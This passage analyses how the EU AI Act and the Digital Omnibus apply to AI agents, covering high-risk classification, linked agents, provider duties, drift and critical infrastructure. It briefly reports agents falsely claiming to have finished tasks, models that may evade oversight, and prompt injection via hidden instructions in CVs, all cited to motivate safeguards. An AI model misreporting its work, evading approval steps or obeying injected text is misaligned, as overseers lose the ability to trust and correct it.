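The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The EU's machinery regulation will set the duties for an agent that works as a safety component in an industrial robot, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

More agents will be high-risk through Annex III. Its eight areas are:

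- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only the uses it lists within each area, so working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk. In education, for example, it covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. An agent that drafts a school's timetables does none of these. Critical infrastructure has its own rules about safety components, which need a separate check.

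Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on small details of its use. Suppose the wholesaler wants an agent to decide which shops may buy furniture on credit. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings), but not of companies. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that assesses only limited companies, but it does cover one that also assesses individuals, even if they are a small part of its work.

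Sole traders are hard to classify. The draft counts them as natural persons, even in their commercial activity. But in one of its examples, the European Commission places a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business outside the category if the system uses only business data. A wholesaler with many sole traders among its customers should either prevent the agent from accessing their personal financial data or treat the agent as high-risk.

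Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions does not change its class. Breeze has approval on by default, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk with or without it. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight to argue that a system isn't high-risk.

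### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk under Annex I. To qualify, a system has to meet only one of four conditions, but the Commission wants regulators to interpret all of them narrowly.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
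|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting scanned visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a finalised decision | Producing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
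| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending a result in a particular case |

The exception doesn't cover a system that profiles people, even if the system meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. Merely sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. An agent that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers profiles them, so the exception is of little use in hiring and consumer credit.

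The exception suits simple tools better than agents. The visa tool in the table qualifies only if it does not suggest next steps, and most of an agent's work is choosing the next step. A builder could restrict an agent enough to qualify, but would then have little reason to use one.

A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Regulators can request the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A deployer can look the system up in the database before buying it.

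### Linked agents

Builders often divide a job among several agents. In recruitment, one agent might collect CVs, a second might copy qualifications into a table, a third might compare them with the job advert, and a fourth might write to the candidates. The second agent might qualify as a narrow procedural tool if it worked alone.

The draft has a rule against splitting a system to escape classification. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The European Commission extends this to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The four recruitment agents are therefore a single high-risk system, and the one that fills in the table loses its exemption.

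Under paragraph 76, a connected tool can still qualify for the exception if it performs a procedural or preparatory function that is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence a case. An agent that only books rooms for the interviews should pass this test.

Under paragraph 90, which is worded less carefully, a system loses the exception if it influences an individual decision as part of a larger system, "or" if it belongs to a complex interconnected system such as an agentic one. Read literally, a tool for finding duplicate files would lose the exception just because a builder connected it to an agent. This is probably a drafting mistake. The sentence refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it must mean paragraph 75. Until the Commission corrects it, a builder who relies on the exception for one part of an agentic system is taking a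 risk.

These paragraphs also don't settle who is the provider of the combined system. If one builder sells all four recruitment agents as a package, that builder is clearly the provider. If an employer buys them from four suppliers and connects them itself, it has arguably developed a new system and put it into service. That would make the employer the provider, even if it wrote only a few instructions telling each agent where to send its results.

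### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which a deployer, or any other third party, can take on a provider's duties.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider of someone else's high-risk agent is to rebrand it. A recruitment agency that buys a high-risk candidate-screening agent and offers it to employers under its own name becomes the provider, though the agency and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. The rule covers only systems that are already high-risk, so putting a new logo on an ordinary customer-service agent does not trigger it.

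A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk afterwards. A change is generally substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A bank might buy an agent that scores loan applicants from their account history, then connect it to new sources of personal data and let it reject applications by itself. If the original provider assessed neither change, the bank has probably become the provider.

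The third way is to change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This is the most likely way for agents, because a single sentence of instructions can change an agent's purpose. If HubSpot had consistently ruled out recruitment in its materials for Breeze and the wholesaler still used the agent to rank job applicants, the wholesaler would become the provider of a high-risk system.

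If HubSpot had instead marketed Breeze for any business task without excluding any uses, Breeze would have been high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. The wholesaler would not have changed Breeze's purpose, so HubSpot would remain the provider and the wholesaler would only be a deployer. The wholesaler's legal position therefore depends heavily on HubSpot's documents, and it should read them before giving the agent a new task.

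When a provider's role passes to someone else, the original provider normally has to help the new one. The Omnibus specifies that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Regulators can now fine a company that doesn't cooperate. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

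A builder therefore has reason to exclude high-risk uses, because doing so keeps its agent out of the high-risk category and removes its duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, and it isn't clear how this fits with the original provider's right to refuse that help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

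### What applies now and what waits

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 prohibitions and the duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
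| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Article 5 prohibitions apply to the providers and deployers of every agent. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and warns that builders may need to design safeguards against these practices. A sales agent that learned to pressure confused elderly customers into ruinous purchases could break these rules even if nobody had told it to do so.

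Another prohibition covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Typing rhythm and facial expressions count as biometric data, but the words someone types do not. An employer's agent that infers stress from staff's typing rhythm is therefore far more likely to be prohibited than one that detects an angry tone in their messages.

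*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, explains that the Omnibus extended the Article 5 list from eight prohibited practices to ten. The additions concern realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for making such material, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material. Anyone building an agent with image tools needs to check its safeguards now.

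Under Article 50, providers must design an agent so that people dealing with it know it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the wholesaler's agent emails a supplier's staff, HubSpot must therefore make sure the agent can identify itself as AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. An agent that only restarts servers may not need to disclose anything.

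The Commission issued guidelines on these rules on 20 July 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. The AI Office has also produced a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to the law firm COBALT.

Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems. Under the Omnibus, they no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. Other EU laws apply alongside the Act. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith counts at least nine legal instruments that anyone building, selling or deploying agents has to plan for. Which ones apply can depend on what the agent does, such as sending an email, processing a refund or screening a CV.

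The high-risk rules are late mainly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

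The delay covers Article 25 and all of Article 6 except the paragraph on guidelines. So, strictly speaking, no agent is high-risk yet, and no deployer has become a provider by repurposing one. A company that classifies its agents today is preparing for rules that apply from December 2027.

Systems that reach the EU market before the relevant date will be subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. A system's market date is the date when the first unit of its type and model went on the EU market. If a recruitment agent's first customer started using it in November 2027 and its design stayed the same, an employer could sign up for it in 2029 and neither the employer nor the provider would have high-risk duties. The Article 5 prohibitions would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design never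 changes.

Few agents will keep this exemption for long, because builders regularly add tools, rewrite instructions and move to newer models. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design. It probably is if the new model ranks or scores people differently. A builder could therefore lose the exemption if its supplier retires the old model and it has to switch to a new one.

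## What high-risk status requires, and whether agents can meet it

Suppose a builder sells the four recruitment agents described earlier as one package, using a model it rents from another company. The package collects applicants' CVs, copies their qualifications into a table, ranks the applicants against the job advert and writes to them. The furniture wholesaler buys the package to hire warehouse staff. The package counts as a single high-risk system, with the builder as provider and the wholesaler as deployer. From December 2027 both will have duties under the EU AI Act, and the builder's will be much heavier.

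### What the builder must do

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In recruitment, the obvious risk is discrimination. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it ranked CVs lower if they mentioned women's activities, a pattern that came from past hiring data. Article 10 also requires the builder to examine its data for bias.

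With an agent, the builder also has to decide which actions the system may take by itself. The recruitment agent, for example, might book interviews alone but need a person's approval before it rejects anyone. Luca Nannini, Smith and their co-authors call this limit the automation boundary. They think the wholesaler should be able to adjust it, and that a single setting for a whole class of actions is usually too coarse.

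Article 12 requires the system to log its activity automatically. For an agent, Smith and colleagues argue, the log has to show why it chose one tool over another, why it dropped a plan, and which earlier step influenced a later one. They found that common frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, don't yet produce records of this quality. The builder also can't rely on the agent's own account, because agents in one red-teaming study reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. The builder should therefore also log what happened in the applicant database and the mail server. These logs will contain a lot of personal data, so data protection law limits how much the builder can keep.

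Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the agent be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Checking the table of qualifications afterwards may be enough, but a person should approve a rejection email before it is sent, because nobody can take it back. The approval step should be built into the software around the model. A model may have learned in training to evade oversight, so an instruction in its prompt doesn't guarantee that it will wait for approval. The software can pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision, so that the agent can continue with the rest.

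Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the builder must state accuracy figures in the instructions. Security is a problem because CVs come from strangers, and an applicant could hide instructions in a CV to rank them first. Telling the model to ignore such text helps only a little. Smith and colleagues would instead limit what each part of the system can do, so that the component that reads CVs cannot send email, whatever its prompt contains. The recruitment agent also combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. Smith and colleagues cite February 2026 advice from Spain's data protection authority that an agent should not combine these three without human oversight.

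The builder then assesses its own recruitment agent, and no regulator approves the agent before the first customer uses it. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The builder sets up a quality management system, writes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the agent in the EU database.

After release, the builder must monitor the agent and report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 73 gives the builder at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that systematically rejected older applicants could cause one without physically hurting anyone. The duty depends on a causal link between the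 system and the incident. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be hard to establish when the harm came from a combination of model, tools and settings that different companies control.

### What the wholesaler must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The wholesaler must:

- use the agent according to the builder's instructions
- assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to intervene
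- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the builder and the authorities if it presents a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them

If existing staff can apply for the job, the wholesaler must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must also use the builder's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to carry out. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

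Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A city council using the agent would need to do this assessment, but a private employer outside these groups would not.

Gardhouse and colleagues find this list worryingly light, because the deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. They read the law as requiring a builder to design and describe oversight measures, but not clearly requiring the wholesaler to implement them. This seems too pessimistic. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing the measures the provider has indicated, and that freedom would make little sense if they could skip the measures. A deployer that ignored a plain instruction to have a person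 approve every rejection would also fail to follow the instructions for use. The criticism has more force when the instructions are vague, because a phrase like "Ensure appropriate human review" gives the wholesaler almost nothing to follow and a regulator little to enforce.

### Written agreements and the model supplier

The builder needs its suppliers' help to meet all of these requirements. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For the recruitment agent, these third parties include the model's developer and, for example, the companies that supply its CV-reading software and interview calendar. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt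 unless the component is a GPAI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

The agreement with the model's developer matters most, because the general duties in Article 53 leave much of the detail open.

| The builder's task | What it needs from the model's developer | What the Act gives it without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the agent's limits to the wholesaler | Where the model fails, and how often | Documentation that allows a "good understanding" of the model, in unspecified detail |
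| Check for discrimination | Test results for different groups, or access to run its own tests | No explicit duty to disclose bias, though a general duty to support customers' compliance arguably covers it |
| Support the wholesaler's data protection assessment | The origin and purpose of personal data in the training set | High-level information on data; whether the developer owes more is unsettled |
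| Keep the agent within what it assessed | Warning before the model changes | Up-to-date documentation, with no set notice period |

Gardhouse and colleagues note that a developer could describe its model as good at most things, add a few general caveats, and leave a builder with few ways to demand more. A builder can complain to the AI Office if it suspects the developer is breaking the rules, but a small company may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Poor documentation doesn't reduce the builder's own duties. According to Smith and colleagues, the builder's risk assessment has to cover the model's weaknesses whether or not the developer disclosed them.

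Article 25(4) works badly for agents that find new tools while running. Some agents can search an online registry and connect to a tool that nobody had considered. The builder can't have signed an agreement with that tool's supplier, and the supplier is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so it owes the builder nothing. The simple solution is to limit the agent to a fixed list of approved tools. This would barely restrict a recruitment agent, which needs only a few tools, but it would restrict an agent sold for open-ended research much more.

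### The argument from drift

Smith and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, and so cannot lawfully go on the EU market. An agent drifts when its behaviour gradually changes after release without being updated.

Suppose the recruitment agent stores in memory how the wholesaler's managers respond to its rankings. Over several months, the managers skip a few applicants with career gaps, and the agent records this as a preference. It then routinely ranks such applicants lower, which disadvantages women returning from maternity leave, even though its model, code and instructions have not changed.

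The argument then goes as follows.

1. Before release, the builder has to show that the agent meets the requirements, which means assessing how it behaves and within what limits.
2. A later change that the assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance or the intended purpose, is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment.
3. The builder must therefore be able to tell whether the agent is still within the limits it assessed.
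4. If drift is untraceable, the builder can't tell. It can't distinguish a real shift from the ordinary variation of a system that may answer the same question differently twice.
5. It therefore can't show that it meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, oversight and monitoring after release, and a provider that can't show compliance may not sell the system.

Choosing from a documented set of tools, looking things up or learning within one session doesn't count as drift in this sense if the builder foresaw and tested it. Retraining the model on customers' data may require a new assessment unless the builder planned for it in the original one. Most of the difficulty comes from memory that lasts between sessions and from tools that the agent combines in ways nobody anticipated. Builders can't test every combination in advance, because an agent with ten tools that takes eight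 steps has 10^8, or 100 million, possible sequences.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to agents whose drift is untraceable, and how many agents fit that description is an empirical question. A system whose behaviour nobody can track will fail almost any law that requires tracking. Smith and colleagues themselves describe what would make drift traceable: regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and policies, continuous comparison with its behaviour at the time of the assessment, and a threshold that triggers a review. The builder of the recruitment agent could also remove most sources of drift by switching off memory between sessions, fixing the list of tools and staying on one version of the model, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

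The paper is more pessimistic about systems of several agents. It says that no validated methods for measuring drift in such systems have been published yet. If regulators insisted on validated methods, even a careful builder would struggle. But the paper also accepts that a builder need not have solved every engineering problem before release, provided the builder has identified the risks, documented how it reduces them and can detect when that isn't working. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second looks closer to how product safety law usually works.

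The Commission also hasn't said whether a builder has "foreseen" drift if it predicted how far the drift could go but not how it would get there. If predicting the range is enough, a builder could set out in advance how far the rankings may move and which movements would trigger a new assessment. If it isn't, builders will have serious trouble using agents with long-term memory for high-risk purposes.

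When the paper appeared in April 2026, the high-risk rules were due to start that August. They now start in December 2027, so no agent is barred on these grounds today, and the paper's "currently" has to be read as "from December 2027". An agent released before then may avoid the problem for longer under the exemption for older systems, since a memory that slowly fills up is arguably not a significant change in design.

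### Performance, misuse, oversight and divided responsibility

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act suits systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles, and that agents have none of these.

On performance, they object that accuracy requires a right answer to measure against. An image classifier's label for a photograph can be checked this way, but a ranking of forty applicants for a warehouse job can't, because there is no agreed correct order. Consistency has the same problem, because in practice it means how much the accuracy score varies over time. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, fits agents better, but Article 15 mostly describes it in terms of technical faults and backup systems. An agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted may have no such fault.

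Their main example is a small office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version of the shop at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a recruitment agent also deals with people who would gain from persuading it to favour them, and testing its accuracy on old CVs would not show whether they can.

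The objection to accuracy is right, but the builder can still check whether the ranking changes when only an applicant's name changes, or how often experienced recruiters strongly disagree with the agent. Article 9 also requires the builder to look for risks that an overall score misses. But it covers only risks that the builder can reasonably reduce through design or through information to users, so harm that emerges unpredictably in use may fall outside it.

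The Act's most demanding duties on misuse fall on developers of models with systemic risk, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their output, which covers the CV with hidden text. Its examples, such as poisoned training data, concern attacks at a single point, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues worry more about a long series of harmless-looking actions that add up to something harmful. The examples are not exhaustive, so a regulator could apply the article to such attacks, but the text gives builders little help in deciding what to defend against.

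They also find the Act's approach to human oversight ill-suited to agents. A stop button works if a person can follow what the agent is doing and notice a problem in time. Automatic shutdown needs someone to have predicted the triggering event, and reversing an action needs a safe state to go back to. Agents that work very fast, or in large groups, may meet none of these conditions. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent. These objections are serious for an agent that trades securities or reconfigures a network, but weaker for recruitment, which already takes weeks. The builder can have the agent hold every rejection until a manager has read the file, and the wholesaler still saves most of the work. A manager who approves two hundred rejections in ten minutes may be the harder problem, and that is more a staffing failure than a design failure.

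Responsibility is also divided among parties that each know only part of the system. The developer knows the model, the builder knows the scaffold, the wholesaler knows how its managers use the agent, and tool suppliers know their own services. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office, or another central body, should pool the information that companies already report under the Act.

A company that takes an open-weight model, puts it in a working loop and connects it to a live database for its own use is both provider and deployer under the Act. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) goes further and argues that the split between the two roles "collapses" when a company builds such a system, which is an overstatement. The Act is less clear about systems that several companies assembled together, and about who is responsible for behaviour that none of their parts shows separately.

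### Whether the Act is flexible enough, or already too demanding

Smith and colleagues also offer the best defence of the Act. The Act has no category for agents, which they regard as deliberate. Legislators defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need rewriting each time the technology changed. The same duties apply to an agent that ranks applicants as to an older scoring program that does so, because the applicant faces the same risk. Oversight must also match the system's risks and autonomy, and details can come later through standards, guidelines and limited amendments by the Commission. On this view, the framework is "operating as designed" when it keeps an untraceable agent out of recruitment.

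The two papers agree on many of the facts but differ on what to blame. If nobody can measure whether an agent still treats applicants fairly, Gardhouse and colleagues mostly blame the law for not fitting agents, while Smith and colleagues mostly conclude that the agent isn't ready for the job. The second view is more convincing for recruitment, because an employer has other ways to hire and a mistake harms the rejected applicants. Smith and colleagues still describe the mismatch between one-off assessment and continuous change as the deepest tension in the framework, and they want the Commission to use its power to review the Act before disputes accumulate.

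The opposite complaint, that the Act already requires too much, has had more political success. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in response to the Draghi report on Europe's competitiveness, as part of a plan to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029. The final law delayed the high-risk rules and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), eased requirements for some categories of business.

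The complaint has some merit. The recruitment builder needs expertise in discrimination law, security and statistics, and may also have to satisfy several other EU laws. It can't always be sure which rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. A five-person company can't spread these costs over thousands of customers as a large supplier can. The Omnibus has mainly given such companies more time, leaving the core requirements for a recruitment agent in place. The Act may be both too demanding and too weak, since a small builder could spend heavily on documentation and still have no accepted way to measure drift.

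### One standard published, and most still missing

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test. Smith and colleagues list seven main standards and four supporting ones. The main standards cover quality management, risk management, logging and oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, and bias. Only the quality management standard was out by October 2026. A published standard becomes legally harmonised only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

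Without that presumption, the recruitment builder can still comply, but it has to show this from the text of the Act. It chooses its own tests, decides what result is good enough, and writes down why, and a regulator may later disagree. In most cases, the builder would also be the only one to have checked the work before release.

The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or similar tools. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028. Unless the legislators delay the rules again, they will start on those dates even if the standards aren't ready. If standardisation fails, the Commission can issue common specifications.

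Smith and colleagues expect that even the finished standards won't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. Gardhouse and colleagues say the accuracy standard will describe how to measure accuracy but won't set a pass mark.

Some builders hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it is not a substitute for meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The standard covers risks to the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people outside the organisation, such as applicants.

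### Who enforces the rules, and with what

A national market surveillance authority will supervise the recruitment agent because its builder didn't develop the model. National authorities will also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall to the AI Office, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The authorities have strong formal powers. They can demand documentation and datasets, enter business premises, make unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a system, and can ask third parties to cut off access to the interface customers use to reach it. Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized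 companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

Staffing is the weaker part. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, in six units that do much besides enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of frontier agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 200 people working on the Act as a whole.

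For most recruitment agents, though, the national figures matter more, and fewer are available. A German draft law from September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body, which would also have to run a test environment for companies and an advice desk. Smith and colleagues report that Finland was the first member state with fully working enforcement, in January 2026, and that no authority had announced an enforcement action under the Act as of April.

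Since nobody outside the company has to inspect the recruitment agent before release, these authorities provide the main external check, and they will depend heavily on others to report problems. Anyone can complain to the national authority, and whistleblowers have legal protection. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, but they may have claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination. A single rejected applicant can rarely show a pattern. The wholesaler's own overseers, if they read the logs, are best placed to notice one.

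## Tools for power, water, transport and digital infrastructure

Agents are also used in power grids, water networks and data centres, where one mistake can affect thousands of people. Point 2 of Annex III to the EU AI Act classes some of this software as high-risk, with effect from the same date in December 2027 as for recruitment software. The European Commission interprets point 2 narrowly, so much of the software that could disrupt an essential service falls outside it. For that software, other laws on security and resilience matter more, and most of them bind the company that runs the infrastructure, which may not have built the agent.

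### Three conditions for high-risk status

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk under point 2 only if it meets three conditions.

1. Its provider intends it to be a safety component.
2. It is for managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
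3. Its deployer is a critical entity, meaning that an EU member state has formally designated it under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive.

The first condition probably excludes the most software. For infrastructure, the European Commission wants to know whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevents physical harm to people or property. The system must do at least one of six things:

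- detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detect a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to skip
- prevent harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal
- control or limit harm
- reduce the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop
- control or supervise another system that does one of these jobs

Software that only informs, organises or optimises doesn't qualify, nor does software used solely for cybersecurity. Whoever classifies the system should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

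The second condition is broad for digital infrastructure, including cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and public phone networks, but for transport it covers only roads. AI in trains or aircraft may still be high-risk under Annex I, through the product laws for those industries. Point 2 does not cover the oil and hydrogen sectors or safety components in nuclear energy production, although it could cover a component in the ordinary electrical part of a nuclear plant.

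The third condition, designation, has the weakest legal basis. The draft's overview lists only the first two conditions, and the designation requirement appears later, in paragraph 190. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reads the draft the same way as McCann FitzGerald. But the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive, which defines it as an asset, network or system "necessary for the provision of" an essential service and doesn't mention designation. A court could therefore decide that a city's water pressure monitoring is critical infrastructure even if the government has not designated the water company. The Commission's reading gives companies a clearer rule, but it treats identical systems differently depending on who bought them.

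It also creates a problem for builders, who have to classify a system before they sell it. The Commission confirms that a critical entity need not reveal its status to suppliers. It expects some builders to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and some operators to demand this in their tenders without explaining why. A builder that sells a pressure-monitoring agent to water companies in general probably has a high-risk system, because its materials don't exclude those designated as critical entities. If the materials do exclude them and a critical entity uses the agent anyway, that entity may become the provider under Article 25, and the builder may never find out.

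The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems are slightly lighter than those for recruitment systems. Deployers don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and Article 86 gives people affected by these systems no right to an explanation. Providers register the systems with national authorities, so buyers can't look them up in the EU database.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft, gives examples on both sides of the line.

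| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets (fault reports); predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; recognising heavy objects on vulnerable bridges; translating between a control centre and drivers | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything; predicting maintenance, as one precaution among several |
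| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; guarding a site's perimeter | Forecasting demand; warning a control room of outages; monitoring cybersecurity; checking photographs of installed meters |

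Some of these are easy to accept. A demand forecast can be wrong without endangering anyone if other systems handle safety, but a fire alarm exists to protect people, so its failure could kill them.

Other classifications are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection that supports shutdown decisions is high-risk, while an outage warning to the control room is not, although both check grid data for problems and leave the decision to a person. The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, isn't essential, and doesn't act by itself. It adds that a false warning causes no outage, which is true, but a missed warning is the more worrying failure.

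The heating robots are excluded because they can only detect problems. Yet detection is the first of the six safety functions, and a water pressure sensor qualifies although it does little more than detect problems.

The examples also differ in how they treat knock-on effects. A traffic control system that communicates with road users is high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and delay ambulances. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk. The Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability and interrupt the electricity supply, but finds no direct link to harm. A power cut can also delay ambulances, so the link seems about as direct as in the traffic example.

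The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, don't settle the matter. According to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 55* (2024), safety components of infrastructure protect people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". This description fits the fire alarm and the bridge sensor, which the Commission compares to an emergency button, but it fits traffic-light control badly because setting the lights is a large part of what a traffic system does.

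In borderline cases, how a builder describes its product in its own documents may decide whether the product counts as high-risk. An anomaly detector sold "to support shutdown decisions" matches a high-risk example almost exactly, while the same detector sold to help engineers improve the grid later matches one of the excluded examples. In the second case, the builder would still need to make sure that customers could actually use the detector that way and base shutdown decisions on something else.

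### When the tool can act on its own output

Most of the excluded examples are software that produces information for people. An agent can do the same job and also have tools to act on the result.

In the Commission's outage-warning example, the software warns the grid's control centre, and a person can then switch load to prevent the outage. If the network operator lets the software switch load itself, the Commission's point that the software doesn't act by itself no longer holds. The software is then an agent meant to prevent damage by changing how the grid runs, which looks like one of the six safety functions. If the operator is a critical entity and the product was sold only for warnings, this change would probably make the operator its provider under Article 25.

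An agent should still be covered if a person must approve each switch, because human involvement doesn't affect classification. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasoning on outage warnings, which seems to depend heavily on the person in the control room. The two positions are compatible only if classification depends on whether the software can send a command to the equipment at all, with or without approval. A cautious builder should classify on that basis.

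The forecasting agent is harder to classify. It might predict demand and then charge a network's batteries when power is cheap. Its purpose would be to save money, so under the draft it counts as optimisation and is excluded. But a bad forecast could lead it to charge hundreds of batteries at once and overload a local line.

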